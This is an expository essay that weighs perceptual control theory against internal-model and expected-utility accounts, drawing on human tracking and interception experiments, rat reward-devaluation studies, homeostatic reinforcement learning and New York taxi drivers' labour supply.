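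Counting parameters can also help choose between feedback models. Marken had two people track a target with the cursor up to 20 centimetres to one side of it, and both did worse as the sideways separation grew. A loop that controlled the vertical distance between cursor and target could match this decline only with a separate blind spot for each wider separation, which added four parameters. A loop that controlled the angle between them needed no blind spots to do worse at wide separations. A vertical error of 1 centimetre makes an angle of 11 degrees at a separation of 5 centimetres but only 3 degrees at 20, so the loop corrects it more weakly. This loop needed one extra parameter, for random noise, and it also matched the detailed cursor movements better. The sample is very small, but this is a good example of evidence about which variable a person is controlling.

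Parker (2018), in *An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, tested whether a model fitted to one person captures how that person in particular tracks a target. Twenty adults did 15 one-minute tracking runs, another 15 straight afterwards and 15 more a week later. The model's four adjustable numbers (gain, delay, damping and reference) stayed fairly stable for each person over the week and differed between people. A model fitted to someone's first 15 runs predicted the same person's movements a week later with an average error of 1.82% of the target's range, compared with 1.91% for models fitted to other people. The difference was consistent but tiny, which suggests that much of the fit comes from the task, since people who track well have to move in much the same way.

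### Thirteen studies

Parker, Willett and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory*, gathered the published studies that had simulated people's tracking with a PCT model. Of the 193 articles they found, 13 qualified, with a total of 53 participants, or about four per study. They concluded that people act against disturbances and track to their own references, which can differ from the instructions. Models with several levels of loops could also simulate more complex tracking.

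The review is less encouraging about how widely researchers have tested the theory. They had tried the models in only a limited range of tracking conditions, and none of the 13 studies modelled reorganisation, the random process by which Powers thought people acquire new loops. Parker and colleagues called for future work to compare PCT with other models. Such comparisons matter more than larger samples. A tracking study can get reliable results from four people, since each produces thousands of measurements, but even a hundred people would not show that a feedback loop without an internal model fits better than one with an internal model unless researchers tested both.

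### When the handle works backwards

In an experiment published in 1989, Marken and Powers found a change that their own model could not handle. The computer reversed the handle's effect in the middle of a run, without a jolt or any other signal, so that a push that had moved the cursor up now moved it down. Each correction therefore increased the error, which produced a larger correction, and the cursor accelerated away from the target. The person and the model behaved the same way for about 0.4 seconds, after which only the person regained control.

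An error would grow about 32 times larger in 0.4 seconds with the value of k that Bourbon and Powers later measured. Marken's online demonstration, *Levels of Control*, lets anyone try this with a mouse. Users know the reversal is coming, though not when, and still find the runaway virtually impossible to avoid. The runaway lasts about half a second, and users usually overshoot the target on the way back.

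Marken and Powers fixed the model by adding a second loop above the first. The higher loop monitors how well the lower loop is controlling and reverses the direction of that loop's output when it detects a runaway. With this change, the model recovered as the person had.

The shared runaway is strong evidence that the fast part of tracking follows a fixed rule, because a person who worked out each movement from what she could see would be unlikely to keep pushing the cursor the wrong way. The recovery is weaker evidence for PCT, because Marken and Powers designed the second loop after seeing what it had to do. The new loop also gives the model something like a very simple belief. Its switch has two positions, one for each way the handle can work. The switch keeps its position when the error is zero, can be in the wrong position, and changes when control is poor. A useful further test would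 be to warn people just before the handle reverses. If they could then switch direction without any runaway, something besides the quality of their control must be able to set the switch.

Other reversals take much longer to learn. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* reports an experiment in which 20 people used a cursor to track a target that moved unpredictably in two dimensions. The computer rotated the cursor's movements by 90 degrees for half of the people and mirrored them across a diagonal line for the other half. Parts of the target's motion repeated as often as twice a second, which left little time to work out each movement deliberately. Both groups learned to follow the target.

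The experimenters then removed the rotation or reflection and told the participants. Those who had learned the rotation kept partly compensating for it, while those who had learned the reflection showed almost no such aftereffect. The paper's explanation is that the rotation group had adjusted an existing controller and the reflection group had built a new one. This fits PCT's view that people acquire new loops, but it doesn't show that they do so by random changes.

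The aftereffect also bears on what counts as a belief. The people in the rotation group knew that the rotation had gone, but their hand movements still compensated for it. Their controllers therefore held a setting that was no longer right, and telling them about the change did not correct it. This setting was much more isolated from their other knowledge than the driver's belief about her speedometer, so even if we call it a model, it was not the same as what these people believed.

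### Running to where a ball will land

A fielder watching a high ball seems to need a prediction of where it will land. But she can get there by watching how the ball rises in her view. Suppose a ball leaves the bat with a forward speed of 15 metres a second and an upward speed of 20. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres a second every second, it lands 60 metres away after 4 seconds. The tangent of its angle above the horizon is its height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. For three fielders who stand still, the tangent is:

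| Time | Standing at 50 m | Standing at 60 m | Standing at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent rises by the same amount each second. Its rise speeds up if she is too close to the batter, because the ball is going over her head, and slows down if she is too far back. The rule is therefore to run backwards if the rise is speeding up and forwards if it is slowing down. In control terms, the perception is the ball's optical acceleration and the reference is zero.

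A fielder who starts at 70 metres and keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at its initial rate, 2/7 per second, runs forwards at a steady 2.5 metres a second and reaches the 60-metre mark just as the ball does. She needn't know the ball's speed or distance. The rule also works in a headwind, if she can run fast enough, because the tangent can keep rising steadily as the ball's height falls to zero only if her distance from the ball falls to zero too.

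When a ball goes to one side, some researchers think fielders run so that its path looks straight to them. Marken instead modelled catching with control loops for the ball's optical velocity. The ball's path also looked straight from his simulated fielder's viewpoint, although the model did not control straightness. The path a fielder runs is therefore poor evidence of which optical quantity she controls, and PCT does not specify the quantity in advance. To identify it, an experimenter would have to use the test for the controlled variable, for example by changing the ball's flight in a virtual display in a way that disturbed one quantity more than the other.

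Boris Belousov and three colleagues challenged the usual reading of these rules in 2016. They treated catching as a problem of optimal control under uncertainty and found that the best-known catching rules emerged as solutions when the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball. With less time, or slower reactions, the best solution relied more on prediction. A fielder who behaves as if she were cancelling optical acceleration may therefore be doing that, or she may be acting on a good model of the ball. The two explanations should predict different behaviour when she has too little time to watch.

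### Walking to meet a moving target

For a target moving along the ground, a similar rule is to keep its bearing constant. The bearing is the direction from the walker to the target, measured against something fixed, such as north. Sailors treat a constant bearing as a warning, because another ship that keeps the same bearing while it gets closer is on a collision course.

Suppose a target 3 metres away crosses a walker's view at right angles at 0.6 metres a second, and she walks at 1.29 metres a second. If she heads about 28 degrees ahead of the target, her sideways speed matches the target's. The target's bearing then stays constant, and she reaches it in 2.6 seconds. She can find this heading without calculating it, by turning until the bearing stops changing.

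Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, tested this rule in simulations of an earlier experiment, in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked to moving targets. The speeds above are the ones they used. In their version of the rule, the walker changes her rate of turning according to

turning acceleration = −b × (rate of turning) + k × (rate of change of bearing) × (distance + 1)

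The first term keeps her from turning too sharply, and the second turns her until the bearing stops changing. The equation uses only what she can sense at the time and includes no prediction of where the target will be.

The proposed alternative was a walker with an internal model. Like other controllers that combine a Kalman filter with a cost function, the walker estimates its own position and the target's, then acts on those estimates. Its cost is the squared distance from the target at the end plus a penalty on effort. The only adjustable parameter is the size of that penalty, which works as a value.

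With no delay and little noise, the two walkers were almost impossible to tell apart. Straub and Rothkopf adjusted b and k until the rule reproduced the average path of the walker with a model, for effort penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1. They then fitted the model to the rule's paths and recovered penalties close to the original ones. A good fit to people's average paths is therefore no evidence for or against their having a model.

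The two walkers performed differently when Straub and Rothkopf added realistic imperfections. They delayed the walkers' senses by 100 or 200 milliseconds and added varying amounts of noise to their sensing and movement. An attempt succeeded if the walker ended up within 75 centimetres of the target. The walker with a model succeeded at least 75% of the time at every level of noise and delay. The walker without one began to fail with only slight increases in noise, and did worse still with the longer delay. At the highest level of sensory noise, the typical error in each reading was as large as the quantity being measured. Straub and Rothkopf based this level on measurements of how well people judge speed, adjusted for the short time between readings.

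Real people intercept targets reliably despite noise and delay, so Straub and Rothkopf infer that they use some form of internal model. This is good evidence against the bare rule they tested, but weaker evidence against feedback without a model, because that rule uses only the latest reading. A walker who averaged her last 25 readings would reduce independent errors to a fifth without knowing how targets move. Averaging would make her information older, so it might not be enough, but many feedback loops do something similar. Bourbon and Powers's model, for example, accumulates its error over time, which also smooths out brief noise.

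The comparison also favoured the walker with a model, which was given the length of its delay. Straub and Rothkopf took b and k from a fit to people's paths and don't report choosing new values for the longer delays, although a loop with a longer delay generally needs a lower gain. They tested one rule and no new participants, and they acknowledge that their simulations don't prove that people use models. The two kinds of walker differed most in how much their paths varied from one attempt to the next. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that future experiments examine this variation in people, since most studies of interception look only at the average path.

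### Seeing a target ahead of itself

Visual delay was a standard argument for internal models long before these simulations. People need at least a tenth of a second to correct a hand movement by sight, but they can follow a regularly moving target with a much shorter lag. Parker's group measured this in 28 people who used a joystick to track a target for a minute at a time. The cursor lagged behind the target by 54 milliseconds on average when the target moved up and down in a sine wave, and by 221 milliseconds when it moved irregularly.

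The group proposed that the short lag needs no model of the target's pattern, only a perception that the target's velocity has shifted:

perception = target position − cursor position + (weight × target velocity)

This resembles the signal a driver could use to brake early, which added a multiple of the gap's rate of change to the gap. If the target moves at a steady speed, weighting the rate of change by the delay cancels the delay.

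They fitted this model and one without the velocity term to people's movements, assuming delays from almost nothing to about half a second. For regular targets, the model with the velocity term reproduced people's timing better at delays above 85 milliseconds and had a smaller overall error above 170 milliseconds. For irregular targets, the velocity term did not reliably improve the overall fit. The model without the velocity term best matched people's lag when its delay was 235 milliseconds.

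This is a good reply to the claim that people could not follow a moving target so closely without a model of its path. But it leaves open why people would use velocity for only one kind of target when they can see the velocity of both. If the shift were due only to how vision works, it should have shortened the lag for irregular targets too. Parker's group suggested that people can anticipate which way a regular target will move after it stops, but not an irregular one. This is plausible, but it means people's use of velocity depends on what they expect the target to do. The group did not compare their model with one that learns the target's pattern, and they accepted that people may also learn the pattern.

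Other experiments suggest that people do store the path they are tracking. When a stretch of an irregular path is repeated, people get better at tracking it than at tracking new stretches, even if they don't notice the repetition. Velocity alone can't explain the difference, because it is equally visible in repeated and new stretches. These people have stored the repeated stretch, and it helps them even though they couldn't describe it.

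## Evidence from animals that learn what their actions bring

In a tracking task, the error is always visible on the screen. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food, however, cannot see or smell anything that connects the lever with the food, so whatever guides its first press of the day must come from earlier presses. Researchers on animal learning have designed experiments to find out what the rat has stored, and their results are harder to explain with feedback than tracking or catching is.

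### Two criteria for a goal-directed action

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both what the animal knows about the action's effects and how much it wants them now. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell may want food, but it fails the belief criterion because its salivating doesn't depend on knowing that salivating brings food.

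The standard test of the desire criterion comes from an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, which Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others the free kind. When the lever returned, it produced no pellets. The rats that refused the earned pellets pressed it less than the rats that refused the free ones.

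Both groups had been ill and now refused one food. They differed only in whether the lever had produced that food. A theory in which reward only strengthens a link between the box and pressing predicts that both groups would press equally, because the animals still liked the pellets when the link was strengthened.

The lever produced no pellets during the test. If it had, a rat could have pressed, tasted something disgusting and pressed less often just by correcting a present error, so the test would have shown much less. Without pellets, the rats in both groups sensed the same lever and the same empty tray, so the difference in their pressing must have come from memory.

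Brain damage can separate the two ways of adjusting. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) describes rats with damage to a part of the cortex that deals with taste. These rats learned to press levers and pull chains as well as other rats did. But when they had eaten one food until they tired of it, their choice of action changed less than usual in a test without food. It changed as much as usual when the test included food.

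Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion by leaving the food as attractive as before and changing what the action does. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of an action's effect:

ΔP = P(outcome, given the action) − P(outcome, without the action)

Suppose a press brings a pellet 5% of the time, and no pellets come in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets in 5% of those other seconds, ΔP falls to 0. A press is followed by a pellet as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. Rats press less after this change.

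Free pellets also fill a rat up and keep it busy at the tray, so a better design uses two actions and two foods. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The experimenters devalued one food and tested which action the rats chose. They then retrained the rats, gave them one food free and tested their choice again. General fullness can't explain why a rat would give up only one of the actions.

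Knowledge of an action's effect may not control the action. The contingency experiment found that what people with obsessive-compulsive disorder did failed to match what they knew about the effect of their actions. Evidence that someone holds a belief is therefore not enough to show that the belief guides their behaviour, which is why the two criteria concern what the action depends on.

### Learning before there is anything to gain

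Stimulus-response theorists compared the learning animal to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts how the psychologist Edward Tolman attacked this view. Some of the best-known evidence against it came from an experiment on hungry rats in a maze, which Tolman and Honzik published in 1930. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* describes three groups of rats: one always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. The third group was slow until the food appeared, but soon afterwards ran about as well as the rats that had found food from the start.

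The third group had evidently learned the layout while doing so brought them no food. Psychologists call this latent learning. The rats that never found food also got a little faster, perhaps because being let out of the maze was rewarding, but this doesn't explain why the third group improved so abruptly.

*Ambivalent Tolman* warns against treating the early Tolman as a modern cognitive psychologist. When he wrote of "purpose" and "expectation", he was trying to repair behaviourism while remaining a behaviourist, although his wording encouraged the cognitive reading. The case for stored knowledge rests on what the rats did, so it does not depend on what Tolman meant by his terms.

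In a more recent experiment, the animals first learned about something they disliked. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When one metal lever slid into the cage, the rat received a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

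The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it is short of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, when they would normally drink less than 3. Once their sodium had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

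None of these rats had enjoyed that solution before they first approached its lever, so they can't have been repeating an action that had been rewarded. They must have remembered that the lever went with saltiness, and the new state of their bodies made saltiness attractive. However, the experiment doesn't meet the belief criterion, because approaching the lever had never caused the liquid to arrive. It had always arrived whatever the rat did.

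### What a feedback loop would have to store

Perceptual control theory has a reasonable explanation for the behaviour of the rats that developed an aversion to their pellets. Suppose one loop controls the taste of sugar pellets, and its output sets the reference for a lower loop that presses the lever. Illness after eating them lowers the reference for sugar pellets to zero, so the higher loop's output no longer makes the lower loop press. If the rat fell ill after eating the free grain pellets instead, a different reference would fall, and the rat would keep pressing for sugar.

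The explanation works only because the sugar loop is connected to the lever. A lower reference can account for a rat wanting sugar pellets less, but it doesn't determine which of two levers the rat should leave alone. The connection has to hold information about which lever affects sugar pellets. That information can be out of date, as it is when the lever stops working.

This is less than a full belief, because the connection runs only from the outcome to the action. Wanting sugar can prompt the rat to act, but the rat couldn't use the connection to work out what an untried press would bring. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes several theories of action that include such a connection. One of them, the associative-cybernetic model, adds a second connection from the action to its outcome. An animal with both connections could think of pressing the lever because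 it wanted sugar, then hold back because it also expected something else from pressing.

Powers's reorganisation, which stops when an intrinsic error goes away, could form this connection in a rat that is fed for pressing. It doesn't explain Tolman's third group, because their hunger went unrelieved in the maze for ten days, so reorganisation gives no reason for them to have kept any particular route. The salt experiment is even harder to explain this way, because the rats were not short of sodium during training and had practised only moving away from the lever.

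A different problem comes from an older experiment described in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014). Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a yellow key started to deliver water, either to the mouth or through a tube to the stomach. The animals that drank the water soon switched to the yellow key. Those that received it by tube never did, although the same amount was entering their bodies. If relief from thirst were enough to preserve a new connection, both groups should have learned. Powers could reply that water in the stomach relieves thirst too slowly for the animal to connect the relief with a peck. But he would then need some faster signal to explain ordinary drinking, and taste is the obvious candidate.

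Powers's theory can also draw on remembered perceptions, which explain the salt result better. Suppose the lever gives the rat a signal of saltiness that rises from 0 at the far wall to 9 beside the lever. With a reference of 0, the rat stays at the far wall. If a shortage of sodium raises the reference to 9, the same loop brings the rat to the lever at once, with no new learning. This is a neat explanation of a reversal that surprised many learning theorists, and it uses only perception, reference and error.

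However, it requires the rat to perceive saltiness when there is no salt in its mouth. In the decisive test no salt followed, so the perception was false. A perception like this is close to what most people mean by a belief, because the rat acquired it from experience, it represents something absent, and it can be wrong. The driver's perception of accident risk raised the same difficulty.

Robinson and Berridge's own formula has a similar requirement. Leaving aside later rewards, it comes to

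value now = learned value + log κ

where κ depends on the state of the body and is 1 in the state in which the animal learned. If the learned value of the salt lever is −2 and κ rises to 148, log κ is about 5 and the lever's value becomes 3. But this would raise the value of the sugar lever by the same amount unless κ applied only to cues for salt. The formula therefore needs a record of what each lever predicts, and Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats use a sensory memory of this kind.

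Once the rat had found food in the maze's food box, its remembered perception of the box could serve as a reference. The rat would still need to know which turn brought it nearer the box. If it stored how one place leads to another, it would have a model of the maze by Kennaway's definition.

### Reward as progress towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin start from the same idea as Powers, that animals keep certain variables near set levels, but they use it to define reward. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or glucose. An animal's "drive" measures how far that point is from the set point:

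D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* its set level. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With n = 4 and m = 2, a rat that is 4 units short of water and otherwise content has a drive of 16. One unit of water lowers this to 9, so the drink is worth 7. The same drink is worth 3 to a rat that is 2 units short, and −1 to a rat that has had enough. If the first rat is also 5 units short of food, the drink lowers its drive only from 29.7 to 26.6, and is worth about 3.1. Hunger therefore reduces the appeal of water, as other experiments have found for competing needs.

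Separate loops for food and water gave no rate of exchange between the two. This formula supplies one, but only by putting every need on a single scale, as a utility function does. Keramati and Gutkin themselves treat their reward as equivalent to economic utility.

They also prove that an animal seeking as much reward as possible will keep its body as stable as possible, provided it counts later rewards for less. Let each step into the future reduce the weight of a reward by a factor γ, which is below 1. For any course of action that ends at the set point,

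total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so the course with the most discounted reward is the one with the least drive along the way. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a rat's drive is 16. If its drive falls to 4 and then 0, its rewards are 12 and 4, for a discounted total of 15.6. If its drive first rises to 25 and then falls to 0, its rewards are −9 and 25, for a discounted total of 13.5. Without discounting, both courses would total 16, and the rat would have no reason to avoid the dangerous rise in drive.

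The set point thus gives the theory its values, but the animal still has to learn how to reach it. In one version, the animal attaches a value to each response and adjusts that value when the reward is larger or smaller than expected. This animal would fail Adams and Dickinson's test, because it would still value pressing the lever as it did when the pellets were good. Keramati and Gutkin describe another version, in which the animal stores which outcome each action brings. To choose, it predicts each action's outcome and how far that would reduce its present drive. This animal could pass the test if illness changed its estimate of what the pellets would do to its body. It combines knowledge of what actions cause with a measure of how good the results would be, so it satisfies both of Dickinson and Balleine's criteria.

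The theory explains the water experiment by treating taste as an estimate of what a drink will do for the body. An animal does not taste water that enters by tube, so the estimated benefit is zero. The estimate can also be too high, which may be why animals will work for saccharin, although it has no calories. Learning in this theory therefore depends on a predicted reduction in error, and the prediction can be wrong.

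Prediction also lets animals deal with a disturbance in advance. Alcohol lowers rats' body temperature, but when a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop faded over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol the next day, their temperature rose above normal. A loop that responded only to a temperature error would not have warmed a rat that was not yet cold. The rats' response is similar to cooling a room before a party, the example Kennaway's critic imagined.

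Researchers have since extended the theory. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* uses it to simulate how animals approach or avoid salt solutions depending on concentration, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over longer periods. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that the theory covers only rewards that correspond to some regulated variable, and they had no set point to offer for company or novelty.

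### Rats that have to taste the food again

Both this theory and Powers's hierarchy imply that a rat should work less for food as soon as it is less hungry, but rats often don't. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them without giving them pellets. The reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry.

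The rats seem to have pressed because of a stored value, which they could update only by eating the food. This fits poorly with the view that bodily errors set the references for all lower-level control systems. It is also an odd way to maximise expected utility, since the rats worked for the food according to its old value.

Whether a rat has to taste the food again seems to depend on how close the action is to the reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to get water by performing two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In a single later session, the same sequence earned sugar solution. Straight after that session, eight rats had an injection that made them ill. The other eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off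 the sugar.

In a test the next day without sugar, the rats that had fallen ill immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. When the sequence later produced sugar again, these rats soon did less of both actions. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test did less of the first action even when no sugar came.

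This may explain why Robert Rescorla found that rats gave up an action without tasting the devalued food again, whereas Balleine and Dickinson found that rats had to taste it first. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was an early step. Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel. Balleine and colleagues suggest that cues that predict the reward influence the last action directly, while earlier actions depend on the value that the animal remembers from experience. The influence of the cues resembles the one that brought Robinson and Berridge's rats to the salt lever. A single hierarchy in which the body's present state determines every reference would have to be more complicated to produce both influences.

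### Pressing on regardless

Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less for the food they refused, but did not stop. The lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's later suggestion that the remaining presses were habits, triggered by the box itself regardless of the food's present value. The lecture concludes that a single action can come from both processes at once. Its human example, taken from William James, is someone who takes out their own latchkey on arriving at a friend's door.

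How a rat earns its food affects how far it acts out of habit. The earliest devaluation experiments all failed, and Perez and Dickinson attribute this to their schedule of rewards. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time, on average, and the next press collects it. Suppose one press in ten pays on the ratio schedule, and food becomes available about once a minute on the interval schedule. A common formula for interval schedules, with its adjustable constant set to 1, then gives:

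| Presses a minute | Pellets a minute, ratio | Pellets a minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.95 |

On the interval schedule, a rat that doubles its effort gets almost no extra food. Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules in 1983, matching either the chance that a press would produce food or the number of pellets the rats received. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the rats trained on the ratio schedule but not in those trained on the interval schedule. Perez and Dickinson propose that animals learn what an action does from how closely their rate of reward follows their rate of responding, while a separate system builds habits from rewards that come soon after a response. Consistent with the first part of this proposal, people in a 2001 experiment by Reed judged pressing a key to be more effective on a ratio schedule than on a matched interval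 schedule.

Habits are a problem for expected utility as a description of behaviour, because a rat that knows what the lever brings should not press it for food it refuses to eat. Powers can explain habits more easily. The sight of the lever might directly set the reference for pressing, without a higher loop that controls food. Changing the food's value would then not affect pressing, but the rat should press harder if the lever became stiffer.

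Experimenters have found habits surprisingly hard to produce in people. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, a study of psychosis, uses a typical devaluation test. Participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get different snacks, then learn that one snack is worth fewer credits. They choose without seeing what they get, so they have to remember which tilt produces which snack. Healthy people usually manage this, and extra practice doesn't reliably make them worse. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through longer training had failed. A year later, Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that well-practised responses did intrude when people had to answer within a fraction of a second, but not when they had longer.

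Eder and Dignath (2021), in *Associations do not energize behavior*, offer a possible reason. They defend an argument the psychologist Kurt Lewin made a century earlier, that a link between a stimulus and a response doesn't by itself motivate anyone to act. On this view, practice affects how people do something they have already set out to do. For example, the visitor who took out the wrong latchkey was already trying to get through a door.

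## Evidence from choice: earnings targets and gambles

The feedback account and expected utility seldom predict opposite behaviour in experiments on rats, but they sometimes do for choices about work and money. In one exercise, Kennaway asks what an employee who may work as many hours as he likes will do if his hourly rate goes up. If he holds his daily income at $200, he will work 10 hours at $20 an hour but only 8 hours at $25. Economists measure such responses by an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in hours for each 1% rise in hourly pay. A fixed income target implies an elasticity of −1.

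Standard labour theory predicts that people will work more when their wage is briefly high and less when it is low, because one good day hardly changes their lifetime wealth. A worker with a daily target of $200 who earns $20 an hour on Monday and $25 on Tuesday works 10 hours and then 8, earning $400. If he worked 8 hours on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, he would earn $410 for the same 18 hours.

The elasticity also works as a rough version of the test for the controlled variable. It is −1 if a worker controls his income, 0 if he controls his hours, and somewhere in between if his hours are a compromise between the two control loops. No mixture of these loops with fixed references can explain a positive elasticity.

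### Taxi drivers and their targets

New York taxi drivers suit this question because many pay a fixed fee to lease a cab for a 12-hour shift, keep all the fares and stop when they like. In 1997 Colin Camerer and three colleagues published an analysis of several sets of drivers' handwritten trip sheets, the largest covering 1,044 shifts. Drivers who earned more per hour worked fewer hours, with elasticities between −0.62 and −0.19.

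Errors in the records could produce the same pattern. If a driver took $160 in 8 hours but his sheet shows 10, his hourly earnings are calculated as $16 instead of $20, so a day that looks longer also looks less well paid. Camerer and colleagues therefore estimated each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same day. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) reports that this made the elasticities in the two larger samples even more negative, between −1.3 and −0.9. In the smallest sample, the elasticity was close to zero.

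The correction can't remove influences that all drivers share. If many drivers go home early on a holiday, those still working find passengers more easily, so short hours will go with high earnings even if nobody has a target. Farber (2003), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, instead looked at whether drivers stopped or continued after each trip. Hours already worked were a main predictor of stopping, while money already earned was at best a weak one.

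This analysis might have missed a target that changed from day to day. Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, allowed for such a target and found that drivers might have one. But a driver's target varied substantially between days, and most shifts ended before he reached it. Powers could explain the variation by a higher loop that resets the reference each morning, but this explanation predicts very little unless an observer can work out the new setting in advance.

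### A utility function with a kink

Economists who still thought that targets mattered put them into the utility function. In a theory that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin published in 2006, people compare their income with what they expected to earn, and falling short by $10 hurts more than exceeding the target by $10 pleases. Farber gives a simple version for a worker who earns Y in h hours and has a target T:

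utility = (1 + α)(Y − T) − θh^(1+ν)/(1 + ν), if Y is below T

utility = (1 − α)(Y − T) − θh^(1+ν)/(1 + ν), if Y is at or above T

The second term is the burden of work, scaled by θ, and 1/ν is the elasticity the worker would have without a target. The parameter α is the strength of the kink at the target, T. When α is 0.2, a dollar below the target counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar above it.

Suppose a worker expects $20 an hour, has a target of $200 and would have an elasticity of 0.5 without it. If his pay unexpectedly changes for one day, the three accounts predict these hours:

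| Pay per hour | Fixed target | Utility without a kink | Utility with a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| $19 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| $20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| $21 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| $25 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| $30 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 11.0 |

Between about $18.80 and $21.50 an hour, the worker with the kink does exactly what a controller with a fixed target would do. Outside that range he behaves more like an ordinary maximiser. The accounts also differ about expected changes in pay. A worker who knows that Fridays pay well will expect to earn more then, so his target will be higher and he may work longer.

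Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, tested this theory on the data from Farber's earlier studies of 21 drivers. They modelled each driver as having a target for hours as well as income. To avoid the problem of the unpredictable target, they set both in advance at the driver's averages on previous shifts on the same day of the week.

When a driver earned more than usual in his first hour, his hours predicted when he would stop and his income did not. After a poor first hour, only income predicted stopping. This fits the idea that drivers stop mainly at the second target they reach, since on a good day they reach the income target first. With controls for weather, place and time, passing the income target raised the chance of stopping after a trip by about 6 percentage points, and passing the hours target raised it by about 15. Neither an ordinary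 utility function nor a single loop that controls income explains why the predictor changes with first-hour earnings.

### Five million shifts

By 2009 New York's taxis recorded every trip electronically. Farber used these records to repeat the 1997 analysis on about five million shifts by 8,802 drivers. As in 1997, a driver's hourly earnings were estimated from those of other drivers on the same day. This time the elasticity was 0.59, meaning that drivers worked about 6% longer when pay rose by 10%. The elasticity was 0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts, when drivers can more easily change their finishing time.

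A kink should have its strongest effect when pay is close to what drivers expected. Farber calculated that, with modest loss aversion, drivers should behave like target earners on about 98% of days. He seems to have used 0.5 for ν when he meant an elasticity of 0.5, which corresponds to a ν of 2. With that correction, by his formula, drivers should behave like target earners when pay is between 6% below and 8% above what they expected, which still includes roughly nine days in ten. But on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations, the elasticity was 0.38, far from the −1 that target earning implies.

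Some drivers may nevertheless have had targets. Farber estimated an elasticity for each of about 2,500 drivers who had worked at least 750 day shifts or 750 night shifts. About 25% of the day drivers and 11% of the night drivers had negative elasticities, though very few were below −0.25. New drivers' elasticities rose from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 in their third year. Drivers with low elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, which could explain part of this rise.

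These results are strong evidence against the view that drivers generally work to a fixed income target. If a control theorist added a higher loop that controls monthly income, that loop alone would not explain why the day's reference rises when pay is good, because a good morning brings the month's total closer to its reference, which by itself is a reason to work less. To work longer, the driver has to expect that today's pay is better than he could earn on other days, and this expectation can be wrong.

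### Targets that move during the day

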